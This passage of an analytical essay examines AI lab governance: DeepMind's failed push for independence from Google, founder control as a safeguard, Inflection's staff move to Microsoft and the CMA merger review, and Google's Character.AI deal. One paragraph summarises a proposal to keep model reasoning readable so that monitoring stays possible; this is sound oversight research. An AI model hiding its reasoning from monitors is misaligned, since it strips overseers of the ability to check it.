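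Alphabet called off the negotiations in late April 2021, according to Singh. The founders, who had first asked for a company that Google did not control, ended up with a review board made up mostly of Google executives.

DeepMind described the episode much more mildly. Its spokesperson told The Verge that the lab had "explored different structures within the Alphabet group" to support its research. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to raise billions of dollars and leave, though they could both be true if DeepMind discussed structures inside Alphabet with Google while its founders made their own preparations to leave. But DeepMind had just lost a long argument with its owner and had good reason to make it sound like routine planning, so the statement is weak evidence against Mallaby's version.

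### Did the design fail?

By Mallaby's account, the founders later concluded that the talks had been futile. That is hard to dispute, since years of work by expensive lawyers and two term sheets produced no separate company. The founders could reasonably wish they had spent the time on research. Hassabis came to trust his own influence inside Google more than a formal structure.

DeepMind's attempt shows that independence is hard to obtain, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the proposed designs would have worked. The nine-member board never met, no independent director ever voted against Google, and nobody found out whether Google would keep funding a lab that had refused it something.

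A defender of the founders' view could reply that a good design for independence has to be obtainable. The plan required Google to give up control of DeepMind, which was getting more valuable every year, and gave Google no strong reason to do so. If every version of legal independence has this flaw, it hardly matters how well one would work once it existed. This is a serious objection to asking for separation after a sale. The objection is weaker before a sale, when founders still own the company and can refuse to sell or insist on signing the full contracts on the same day as the acquisition.

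Staying with Google has since given DeepMind money that its rivals have to raise. In early 2026 Hassabis told Axios at Davos that the lab felt no "immediate pressure to make ... knee-jerk decisions" about making money, while OpenAI was testing advertisements. Axios suggested that the arrangement he had tried and failed to leave might now be his biggest advantage. An independent DeepMind could have run short of money and sold itself again on worse terms, or cut corners on safety to attract investors.

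But that advantage lasts only while Google chooses to provide it. By August 2026, Hassabis was no longer chief executive, and several engineers told Fortune they worried the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this, saying London remained central and DeepMind kept its research autonomy. Because DeepMind is not a separate company, the firewall consists of habits and reporting lines, which Google can change with a message to staff. Under the nine-seat design, a new chief executive would have needed the support of directors whom Google had not appointed.

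The same message to staff showed that Google can accept the kind of structure it refused DeepMind. Pichai announced that Jeff Dean's new company would be an independent public benefit corporation and said Google was excited to support Dean. The new company does not build Gemini, and Google can invest in it without giving up anything it already controls. DeepMind was asking Google to let go of a lab it had bought and was coming to depend on.

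Hassabis does not seem to have given up on independent boards. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body for AI with a majority of independent directors, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under a government regulator's supervision. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, passing them could become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States, and a lab's owner could then no longer avoid the board's oversight by refusing to sign a contract.

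## Founders who stay in charge as a safeguard

After Alphabet ended the separation talks in 2021, DeepMind had no directors of its own who could oppose Google, but Hassabis still ran the lab. According to Mallaby's biography, he came to believe that he could do more for safety than a board or a charter could if Google's leaders trusted him and included him in their decisions.

Keeping a founder in charge of the lab has strong advantages as a safeguard. The head of a lab knows about a risky model months before it is finished and can move researchers onto the problem the same afternoon. He can also raise it with the parent's chief executive without having to prove that anyone broke a rule. In Grossman and Hart's terms, he exercises many of the owner's residual control rights from day to day, so he can act on the questions that a contract leaves out. Google's executives may also listen more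 readily to a colleague than to outsiders.

But Google can take those rights back. His presence protects safety if he still cares about it as much as he did when he sold the lab, if he keeps his post, and if Google listens to him when safety would cost it money. If he leaves, that protection will continue only if his successor is like him.

These conditions don't matter equally. As an invented example, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the founder keeps his values, an 80 percent chance that the owner listens, and an 80 percent chance that the founder is still in his post when a dangerous decision comes up. If he has left, there is an 80 percent chance that his successor is just as good. If these chances are independent, the safeguard works about 61 percent of the time. Halving the chance that the founder is still there lowers this only to 56 percent, because a good successor can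 usually replace him. Halving the chance that the owner listens lowers it to 31 percent, because neither the founder nor a successor can prevent a dangerous decision if the owner ignores them. The example assumes that the owner is as likely to listen to a successor as to the founder, but a successor may have less influence than a famous founder had.

### A bigger job, closer to Google's products

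Google's merger of DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 gave Hassabis far more authority than he had as head of DeepMind alone. Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Google DeepMind* that Hassabis would run the combined unit and lead the development of Google's most capable general AI systems. Jeff Dean, who became Google's chief scientist, reported to Pichai and worked alongside Hassabis. Dean's first project was a series of models that could handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images.

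The announcement also said that the unit's research would help power Google's next products. Before the merger, DeepMind could miss a deadline without much effect on Google's main business, but afterwards a delay could hold up Google's answer to ChatGPT.

Google enlarged the unit twice in 2024. In April, Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the unit was taking over the remaining Google Research teams that built large models, along with that division's Responsible AI teams. He wanted the Responsible AI teams closer to where Google built its models. This supports Hassabis's argument, because more of the people who looked for problems now worked for him, but it also meant that they were criticising their own boss's models. Google put other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group outside the lab, where it was spending more on testing.

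In October, the team behind the Gemini app, Google's rival to ChatGPT, joined the lab too. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) listed faster deployment of new models as one benefit of the move. By August 2026, the app had more than 950 million monthly users, according to Google. Hassabis therefore had more power to delay a model than he did in 2022, but he also had much more to lose from a delay.

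### Whether Google listened

The best evidence of Hassabis's influence would be a model that he held back or changed for safety reasons, even though this hurt Google. The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro doesn't provide that evidence, because the reported problem was coding rather than safety. Google presented the model in May 2026 and promised to release it the next month, but had still not done so in early August. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritise coding. Google said the model was in testing and acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding.

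Hassabis could be influential without leaving any public trace. If he persuaded Pichai to add a month of tests, neither man would have much reason to announce it. The main weakness of this arrangement is that outsiders cannot tell whether a founder is winning his arguments in private or has stopped making them. DeepMind's health reviewers had less power than Hassabis, but anyone could read their objections in their reports.

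The Pentagon agreement is the most public case of Google's business conflicting with the founders' original demands. Hassabis may have argued against it and lost, but his public defence of working with governments suggests that he broadly agreed with Google. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about whether Google listens to him, because he no longer wanted what he had asked for in 2014.

### Whether he kept his values

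Hassabis may have changed his mind about military work for good reasons, without changing his values. But a founder who is free to use his judgment, which is useful when something unexpected happens, can also give up a commitment that other people were relying on.

Hassabis's ambitions may pull him in different directions. The LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography says that he thinks of himself as a pure scientist who wants to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein did. He also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy who commands humanity's fleet against an alien species in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*. The reviewer wonders whether one aim will get in the way of the other.

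A founder's ambitions for AGI could well conflict with safety. A scientist who hopes that AGI will solve physics has a reason to build it soon. Someone who expects to play a pivotal part in its arrival has a reason to stay in his post until then, and so to avoid any quarrel that might get him removed. He can sensibly give way over a military contract or a rushed release to save his influence for something more important. Each concession may be wise by itself, but if he always gives way, he may lose his post before he has used that influence.

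### The change of August 2026

Hassabis had led the lab under Google's ownership for about twelve and a half years when he became its chair and Kavukcuoglu took over.

The chair of an ordinary company leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Google DeepMind is part of Google, and Pichai's message gave Hassabis no comparable power over Kavukcuoglu. Pichai wrote that Hassabis would advise on models and research. Isomorphic Labs is the only organisation Hassabis still directs.

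One engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, and some of the engineer's colleagues wondered whether it would eventually phase him out altogether. An earlier promotion fits this account. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that Kavukcuoglu had become Google's chief AI architect in June 2025 and would move from London to California. In that job he reported directly to Pichai, and as DeepMind's technology chief he still reported to Hassabis. The lab's second most important manager was therefore already reporting to Pichai more than a year before the change.

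Hassabis called the change his own decision and told staff that AGI felt close and he wanted time to focus on the big picture. Pichai said he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role. Mallaby also rejects the idea that Hassabis was defeated. According to Infobae's summary of his interview with Chatham House, a London research institute, Mallaby called the change the end of the era when a leading AI lab was run from London. But he thought Hassabis had achieved his goal of building frontier AI and now wanted to make sure people used it safely. As in his book, Mallaby may favour Hassabis.

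In *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers thought the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. Hassabis's own message gives this some support. He wrote that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while". Staff told Nolan that Hassabis was rarely around, especially compared with Sergey Brin, who had come out of retirement to work on Google's AI. Google replied that Hassabis was present and often in the London office.

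These accounts are compatible. Google probably moved authority to Kavukcuoglu over a year or more, and Hassabis may have been glad to hand over work that interested him less than AGI. His motives matter for judging how Google treated him but much less for safety, because a founder who has left can't stop a release, whether he chose to leave or the owner pushed him out.

The timing makes the loss more serious. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a Wall Street Journal profile from October 2026, reported that Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, down from the three to five he gave earlier in the year. If he is right, he gave up daily control of the lab shortly before the decisions that he and his co-founders had spent years trying to keep out of Google's control.

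His best reply would be that no single lab can make AGI safe. If Google DeepMind held back a dangerous model but its competitors released similar ones, the public would gain little. Someone who can persuade governments and rival labs to agree on rules may therefore do more good than someone who manages Gemini. This is a serious reason to change jobs, but it differs from the argument for a seat at the table, which was about influencing Google.

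### A successor from inside the lab

Kavukcuoglu is about as close to the founders as Google could have found. He has worked at DeepMind for 13 years, started its deep learning team and helped lead the work on DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games. Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu had championed the lab's mission from the start. Shane Legg also remains.

But Kavukcuoglu was not one of the three founders who asked Google for promises in 2014, and without a chief executive's title he probably has less independence than Hassabis had. Even if he cares about safety as much as Hassabis does, he may find it harder to tell Pichai that Google should delay a model. The next successor might not come from DeepMind.

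### The DeepMind Institute

Six weeks after the reshuffle, on 16 September, Google launched the DeepMind Institute. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) described it as a forum for researchers inside and outside Google. Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, direct it, with Legg as managing editor, according to Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*. Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026) explained that the institute's essays give their authors' opinions and not the company's positions. Authors can therefore disagree with Google, but the company does not have to act on what they write.

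One of the first essays listed by the DeepMind Institute makes a proposal that Google could adopt in its own lab. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work on safety at DeepMind, want developers to preserve their ability to read a model's reasoning. They suggest either limiting how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing out reasoning that people can follow, or requiring developers to show that a less transparent model is just as easy to monitor. If Kavukcuoglu's engineers found a design that did better on coding tests but made the model's reasoning harder to read, Shah and Dragan could point to their essay, but the Institute could not stop him from using the design.

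The Institute's opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, which is a demanding standard. If the agreement that Google and DeepMind signed before the 2014 sale uses a similar definition, the ethics board would gain control very late.

Hassabis developed his proposal for an American standards body in his own essay. The body would eventually write secret tests, so that labs could not train their models to pass them. It could also tighten the system if the situation became serious enough, possibly through a coordinated slowdown among the leading developers. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". But his proposal would have outsiders test the models of every leading lab, including those whose founders are still in charge, so he evidently doesn't think that trusting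 the founders is enough.

### Suleyman's route to Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman lost his position much earlier. He had started DeepMind's health unit, with its panel of outside reviewers, and Ethics & Society, a group that studied the effects of AI. The panel closed in 2018 even though Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, still held a senior post there. After going on leave from DeepMind and then working at Google, he co-founded Inflection with Reid Hoffman in 2022 and moved to Microsoft with most of Inflection's staff in 2024.

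In September 2026, Observer listed him as chief executive of Microsoft AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had hired him to lead the division and its consumer products, such as the Copilot assistant. Observer says his work now focuses on safety frameworks and "humanist superintelligence", his term for extremely capable AI that serves people. He has also written a draft code of conduct for Microsoft that aims to keep its most advanced models under human control.

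Suleyman, whom DeepMind pushed aside, now has a chief executive's title at Microsoft's large AI division, while the founder who kept his post for twelve years is an adviser at the lab he built. Suleyman's career suggests that a founder's influence can survive the loss of his lab, but he took that influence to a competitor, where it does nothing to protect DeepMind. If Microsoft's assistants improve, Google will have another reason to move faster.

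His authority at Microsoft also comes from his employer. He can presumably set priorities for the people who report to him, but Microsoft AI is a division of Microsoft, and Nadella can overrule or replace him. The code of conduct was still a draft in September. Even if Microsoft adopts it, the company could rewrite it later, as Google did with its AI Principles.

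## Microsoft and Inflection: hiring the staff and licensing the models

When Suleyman went to Microsoft in March 2024, most of Inflection's staff went with him, but Inflection remained a separate company. It still has the legal purpose its founders gave it, though it lost nearly everyone working towards that purpose.

### What Inflection had promised

Suleyman and Hoffman started Inflection with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher. Its main product was Pi, short for "personal intelligence", a free chatbot they designed to offer supportive company as well as information. They hoped it would eventually become everyone's tutor and personal assistant.

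Inflection is a public benefit corporation, as Fortune (2023) reported when Pi came out. This is a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) wrote in *An Inflection point* that the company was legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its work affected. Its purpose was to develop AI products that "improve human well-being and productivity" while respecting individual freedoms and benefiting current and future generations. They called the legal form "a modest step in the right direction".

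The purpose is very broad. Almost any useful product improves somebody's productivity, and the wording does not require a safety team or forbid any kind of model. Inflection made its specific safety commitments separately. In July 2023, it and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, and that October it published a policy explaining how it meant to keep them.

According to Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), the company's safety team did not report to the product or technical teams and could delay a launch or scrap a feature. A model that failed the team's tests could not launch. Inflection had asked mental health professionals to check how its models handled difficult conversations, and it was investigating whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. It also promised a technical safety paper, a wider reward scheme for people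 who reported flaws, and research into the risks of AI companions. Days later, at the Bletchley Park summit, Inflection and nine other AI companies joined governments in recognising the importance of working together on safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

An outsider could check these commitments much more easily than the legal purpose, but the commitments were company policy, so Inflection could change them without anyone's consent. Most of them also needed specialist staff.

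### How the deal worked

Less than five months after the summit, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff. It had already invested in the company and lent it money. The two companies had a letter of intent by 1 March 2024, according to the CMA, and announced the deal on 19 March.

Inflection and its shareholders first agreed not to sue Microsoft for recruiting the staff. The Decoder's *Microsoft's $650 million Inflection deal could be a ploy* put the price of this waiver at $30 million. Microsoft then made job offers to Inflection's employees. Most of the 70 accepted, including Suleyman and Simonyan, who became chief scientist of Microsoft AI.

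Microsoft also paid $620 million for a licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could sell the same rights to others. The Decoder reported that Microsoft wanted to offer Inflection's models to customers of its Azure cloud. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted the licence so its new employees could use what they had learned at Inflection without the risk of a lawsuit.

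Inflection was to pass part of the licence fee on to its investors. To keep the remaining company going, Microsoft increased Inflection's line of credit and agreed to lend back some of the engineers it had just hired to provide technical support during a transition period.

The Decoder considered the licence fee excessive because Inflection's models lagged behind those of the leading labs and Microsoft did not get exclusive rights. The total of $650 million comes to about $9.3 million for each of the 70 employees. That sum makes more sense as payment for the cooperation of Inflection's investors, who had put in about $1.5 billion and were about to own a company without its team. The staff could have resigned without the investors' consent, particularly in California, where non-compete clauses are generally void, but Microsoft might then have spent years in court over trade secrets.

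The investors wanted their money back, the researchers wanted more computing power, and nobody in the negotiation had a strong reason to ask for a safety board. When Suleyman and DeepMind's other founders sold their company in 2014, they used their bargaining power to ask for restrictions on Google. Ten years later, Suleyman was going to run Microsoft's AI division himself. The agreements that the CMA listed include no safety commitment, though the CMA removed many details before publishing them.

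### The company that remained

Sean White, a former executive at the browser maker Mozilla, became Inflection's chief executive on the day of the announcement. The company became an "AI studio" that would help other businesses train and adapt models. Inflection had already been exploring this, but the CMA found few earlier documents about it, and those treated business customers as a way to support the personal chatbot. After the deal, business customers took priority over the chatbot.

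Pi stayed online, but in August 2024 Inflection said it would limit free users' messages to reduce the strain on its chips while it built products for businesses. It also let users export their conversations, which could help them move to another chatbot. By March 2025, White was telling Tech Brew (2025) about customers who were experimenting with Inflection's technology for internal support and for searching private data, and gave wealth management as an example. The interviewer asked how being a public benefit corporation fitted the company's "new mission", which was a fair question because helping a bank's staff find documents, though useful, has little to do with giving everyone a personal AI.

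Inflection has since returned to consumer products. In July 2026, Inflection AI (2026) announced a research group called Inflection AI Labs and Pi Journeys, a new version of its chatbot Pi for people going through changes such as becoming a parent or caring for a relative. The company also gave Pi a better memory, reminders and shopping tools. White still runs the company, which describes itself as a public benefit corporation with a mission to improve human well-being and productivity.

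The announcement came from Inflection and gave no user numbers, so it is weak evidence that the business is healthy, though it does show that the company is still operating. Pi now runs on "custom fine-tuned models", meaning models adapted from ones that were already trained. Inflection did not identify the original models, and it no longer presents itself as a competitor to the leading labs. It also did not mention the independent safety team of 2023. A product announcement might well omit that, but a team whose job was to hold back frontier models has much less to do at a company that may not build them.

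### Who could enforce the purpose

Inflection's legal purpose binds its directors only in how they run Inflection. The employees moved to Microsoft, an ordinary corporation whose directors have no such duty. Suleyman may have cared about the public benefit just as much at Microsoft, but he was no longer legally obliged to pursue it, and his employer could overrule him.

A director who took the public purpose seriously could probably defend voting for the deal. Inflection was struggling to win users, and each new model cost more to train than the last. The staff could have left even if the directors had refused to sign, and the company would then have had neither its researchers nor Microsoft's money.

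Few people could have challenged the decision if it had been a bad one. Many public benefit corporations use Delaware law, which lets only shareholders sue directors for failing to balance the public interest, and generally only if they own at least 2 percent of the shares. Pi's users and the public cannot sue. Inflection's large shareholders stood to receive part of the licence fee and had already waived their claims against Microsoft over the hiring. The waiver did not necessarily cover claims against Inflection's own directors, but investors had little reason to bring any. Hoffman also sat on the boards of both Inflection and Microsoft.

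One defence of the deal is that Inflection's researchers could do more for its mission at Microsoft. Microsoft had far more money and users, and it had made the same White House commitments, so the researchers were joining a company with some safety rules. If the goal was to put a helpful assistant in everyone's hands, Copilot was better placed to do that than Pi. This defence is persuasive about spreading the benefits of AI but less so about limiting harm, because Inflection's safety team could delay a launch at Inflection, and nothing in the published terms gave it that power at Microsoft.

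The licence was Inflection's one means of binding Microsoft. Inflection owned the models and could have forbidden particular uses of them. If it had banned Microsoft from using its latest model, Inflection 2.5, to write political advertisements, the ban would have applied for as long as Microsoft used that model. But Microsoft's new employees could have trained a successor from scratch within a year or two, and the ban would not have covered it. The buyer in a deal like this mostly wants the people who will build later models, and a licence restricts only the technology that exists when the parties sign.

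### Why the CMA called it a merger

Inflection and its shareholders had agreed to the deal, so any objection would have to come from a public authority. Britain's CMA asked for comments in April 2024, opened a formal inquiry on 16 July and announced its decision on 4 September (CMA, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024), months after the team had joined Microsoft.

The CMA can review a deal only if two "enterprises", meaning business activities and not legal entities, have come under common ownership or control. Buying bare assets, such as a few vans or an empty factory, does not count. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court upheld a finding that Eurotunnel had acquired an enterprise when it bought the ferries of SeaFrance, a company in liquidation, and a cooperative of former SeaFrance employees went back to work on them. Since that case, the test has been whether the buyer got more than it could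 have got by buying each item separately, and whether the extra value came from the items having worked together before.

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only parts of a business. It said that each employee had decided individually whether to accept its offer, that no offer depended on anyone else's answer, and that some people had stayed or gone elsewhere. Microsoft also said it had no interest in a second chatbot or in Pi's users. It argued that Inflection's consumer and business products depended on each other, so Microsoft had not continued Inflection's business because it took over neither as a going concern.

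The CMA took into account that Microsoft had hired a team with established projects and shared ways of working, which could immediately continue developing consumer AI. Seventy engineers hired from 70 employers would first have had to learn to work together. The CMA thought the team and its know-how would have been enough to count as an enterprise even without the licence. The licence strengthened the case because it let the team keep using what it had already built. The agreement to lend engineers back to Inflection also counted against Microsoft's argument, because Inflection's new staff needed their help to keep things running.

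It also did not matter that the employees had resigned and signed new contracts, because the core of the team had still moved from one company to the other. Microsoft's comparison with ordinary recruitment is also hard to accept, because it paid $30 million for the waiver and employers do not usually pay that much for permission to fill vacancies.

The CMA also had to show that the deal was big enough to review. Inflection's UK revenue was too small, so the CMA relied on another test. Under that test, the merged businesses must supply at least 25 percent of some product in the UK, and the deal must increase that share. The CMA measured share by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had 5 percent or less. The total reached 60 to 70 percent only because the CMA also counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, on the grounds that Microsoft's 2019 investment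 let it influence OpenAI's policy. A buyer with no stake in a popular chatbot might well have made the same deal without a review.

### Why the CMA cleared it

Once it had the power to review the deal, the CMA considered whether there was a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition in consumer chatbots or the foundation models underneath them. It found no such prospect for either.

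Pi ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots in the web data, far behind the ninth. Its share of visits was flat in early 2024 while many competitors grew. Inflection believed Pi's advantage was emotional intelligence, meaning its ability to respond to a user's feelings. Several competitors said other chatbots could do the same, and most knew little about Inflection. Microsoft's internal documents rarely mentioned Inflection. The CMA also spoke to companies that had discussed buying Inflection's models, and none had found anything that made the models stand out.

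The CMA therefore concluded that Microsoft had bought a valuable business, but that losing it as a competitor would matter little. These findings are consistent because a talented team can have an unpopular product. If Pi had been a great success, the CMA would have had a much stronger reason to intervene, even if the safety team had been the same.

### Germany, the European Union and the United States

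Germany's Federal Cartel Office agreed in November 2024 that hiring nearly all of a company's staff and licensing its technology could count as a merger. Under German law, the office can review expensive deals for companies with little revenue, but only if the company has substantial operations in Germany. Inflection did not have such operations, so the office could not review the deal.

The European Commission also thought the deal was a merger, because Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the market. Inflection's revenue was below the EU's thresholds, so the Commission needed national governments to refer the case, and seven did. But on 3 September 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. The seven withdrew their requests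 and the Commission dropped the matter.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the US FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid a review. No public challenge to the deal followed. In February 2026, Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* found that there was still little public guidance from American authorities on such deals, and little litigation.

American law is less clear than British law on whether a team of employees can count as a business. The Clayton Act forbids a company to acquire shares or "any part of the assets" of another if this may substantially lessen competition. US antitrust agencies review most mergers worth more than $133.9 million before they close, according to Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector*. Microsoft paid Inflection nearly five times that amount, but companies do not notify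 the agencies when they hire a group of employees.

David Wong argues in the Yale Law Journal that employees' skills can be an asset under the Clayton Act, as the National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* explains. In his view, hiring a start-up's leaders and core technical team could be an acquisition even if the start-up stays independent. One objection is that a company doesn't own its employees, so it has nothing to sell. Courts might also worry about discouraging ordinary recruitment, which raises wages and lets people leave bad employers. The CMA largely avoids both problems because it considers whether a working business has moved, regardless of whether anyone owned the people in it. According to Mintz, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that no single rule could settle when hiring becomes an acquisition, but that his agency might issue guidance.

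### Why merger review does not ask about safety

Competition authorities protect customers from having worse choices. Mergers can reduce quality as well as raise prices, and safety can be part of quality. The CMA listed safety among the measures people use to assess foundation models, and competitors said it matters in a chatbot, along with accuracy, price and speed. If two companies with popular chatbots were competing for parents by adding better protections for children, an authority could object to a merger that ended that competition.

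This would cover only the kinds of safety that customers notice and want. A parent may switch to a chatbot that treats children better, but few customers would switch because a model might help a stranger make a biological weapon. The test also gives little weight to small companies. Even if Inflection's safety team had been the best in the world, losing it would have made little difference to competition, because so few people used Pi.

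Competition can conflict with safety. In 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An agreement to slow down reduces competition, whatever the reason for it. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", the kind of motive that competition officials have learned to suspect.

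The CMA could not have approved the Inflection deal on condition that Microsoft keep an independent safety team. At this stage of an inquiry, it can accept promises from companies instead of ordering a longer investigation, but those promises must address a loss of competition, and it had found no such loss.

British ministers have somewhat wider powers. They can intervene in mergers on a few public interest grounds, including media plurality and financial stability, and could add AI safety to the list with Parliament's approval. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 also lets the government impose conditions on the acquisition of a company or technology if the deal threatens national security. The Act might apply to a model that could help with weapons, but not to a chatbot that gives bad advice to lonely people. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign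 investments for security risks, so it would have had no role when Microsoft hired Inflection's staff, because both companies are American.

A condition imposed by a public authority would have an advantage over a promise in a sale contract, because the authority could enforce it without owning shares in the lab or working for its new owner. The authority would still have to define what a safety team must be able to do and check that the buyer complied, and competition officials have little experience with either.

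### Larger deals and a warning from Washington

Other technology companies have since copied the form, sometimes at far higher prices. The table compares the Inflection deal with three later ones.

| Company and buyer | Date | Reported fee | Staff hired | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft | March 2024 | $650 million | Two co-founders and most of 70 staff | Pi, the models and a new management team |
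| Windsurf, Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers | The product and most of the staff, soon sold to Cognition |
| Groq, Nvidia | December 2025 | About $17 billion or $20 billion | Founder Jonathan Ross and other executives | A company that still operates independently |
| Contextual AI, Google DeepMind | May 2026 | $80–90 million | Chief executive and more than 20 researchers in all | Not reported |

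The fees for Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, and Contextual AI come from a Reuters story on CNA. The two figures for Groq appear in the National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal*. The Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq* reported that Groq was still operating independently. Groq designs chips for running AI models, so its deal has less to do with a lab's safety mission, but it shows how large these arrangements have become, since even the lower figure is 26 times what Microsoft paid Inflection.

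After a deal like this, the remaining company can be sold quickly. Cognition, a rival, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf three days after Google announced its deal. If Windsurf had made safety promises, the people who made them would have been at Google, while the product would have belonged to Cognition, which had not made them.

Even if the law treated hiring a team as an acquisition, the American agencies might not have heard about the Contextual AI deal in advance, because its fee was below the $133.9 million reporting threshold. The fee was also roughly what investors had put into the company in its 2024 funding round, so they could get their money back without finding a buyer.

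In March 2026, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, told Reuters that companies' use of such deals to sidestep antitrust scrutiny was a "red flag" (CNA). Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, worried that companies might hire talented people mainly to keep them away from competitors (Mondaq). By September the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid a review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). It had sent a formal request for information (National Law Review). Nvidia said the arrangement supported innovation. The department has also looked into Google's deal with Character.AI.

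If American authorities begin to treat these deals as acquisitions, a buyer will have less reason to leave a separate company behind and may buy the whole lab. A full purchase would make the buyer responsible for the lab's existing products and users, though it would not make the buyer care more about safety. It would also trigger any protections in the lab's charter that depend on a change of control.

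## Google and Character.AI: who answers for the product left behind

Google hired back Character.AI's founders less than five months after Microsoft hired the people who built Inflection's chatbot. Inflection's chatbot had few users, while Character.AI had millions, many of them teenagers. A 14-year-old Character.AI user had died by suicide that February. His mother later sued the company, its founders and Google, and her case became the main test of whether Google shares responsibility for the app.

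### The deal of August 2024

On 2 August 2024, Character.AI announced that Google would license its language models and rehire its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. According to press reports at the time, about 30 of some 130 staff moved to Google. Potter Anderson (2024), a law firm that advised Google, described the licence as non-exclusive, like the one Microsoft got from Inflection. Most staff stayed to work on the product, and the company's general counsel became interim chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*.

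Google is usually reported to have paid $2.7 billion, more than the $2.5 billion valuation used for the investors' buyout. The payment may include money for the company itself, since Reuters' *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024) reported that the start-up would receive more funding. Google also gave up a convertible note, a loan it could have turned into shares, so it ended up with a smaller claim on the company's equity than before.

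Shazeer's return was a key reason for the deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. Google made him a co-leader of Gemini.

Character.AI gradually stopped building its own models. When it announced the deal, it said it would put more resources into post-training, which means adjusting how an already trained model behaves, and would use "our own or externally available" models, as quoted in CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. A year later, its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told Wired that the company had given up its founders' ambition to build AGI. It was relying more than ever on other companies' publicly released models, such as Meta's Llama, according to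 Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*.

### Why the founders had left Google

DeepMind's founders wanted restrictions on their technology, and Google resisted some of them. Shazeer and De Freitas had nearly the opposite disagreement with the company. They had developed LaMDA at Google, a model trained on dialogue that could talk about almost anything, and in 2021 they asked to release it publicly. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees had warned that people would read too much into a chatbot's words, because people naturally assume that somebody meant the words they read. This account comes from the mother's complaint, as summarised in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025).

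The pair left that November. Contrary Research, part of an investment firm, writes that Sundar Pichai personally asked them to stay and that Shazeer wanted to get the technology to billions of users. The two men launched Character.AI's chatbots on the web about a year later.

The complaint also alleged that the founders set up Character.AI to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, and then returned to Google, leaving a "shell of a company" behind. Leaving Google did free the founders from its rules, and Google later got their technology without putting its name on the app. But it seems unlikely that anyone planned this in 2021, because Google was trying to keep the founders and would have had to expect to pay billions to get them back. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 probably changed Google's view of what their work was worth.

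Google's caution did little for the public. The company avoided the risks of releasing a chatbot under its own name, but its former employees could still raise money and release one themselves. In May 2023, Google began supplying the computing power for that chatbot and received the convertible note in exchange.

### Who could make the app safe

After the deal, Character.AI still controlled the app. It could check users' ages, remove characters, filter replies and change the model's behaviour in post-training. None of this required someone who had helped invent the transformer, and most of the people who did such work had presumably stayed. The loss of 30 researchers may therefore have mattered less for children's safety than for the company's chances of building AGI.

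Some problems are harder to fix without the people who trained the model. Suppose a moderator had noticed in September 2024 that a character kept turning romantic with users who said they were 13. A filter could have caught the obvious phrases, but finding out why the model produced these replies might have required someone who knew how it was trained, and many of those people now worked at Google. Microsoft had agreed to lend engineers back to Inflection during a transition period, but published accounts of the Character.AI deal mention no similar arrangement.

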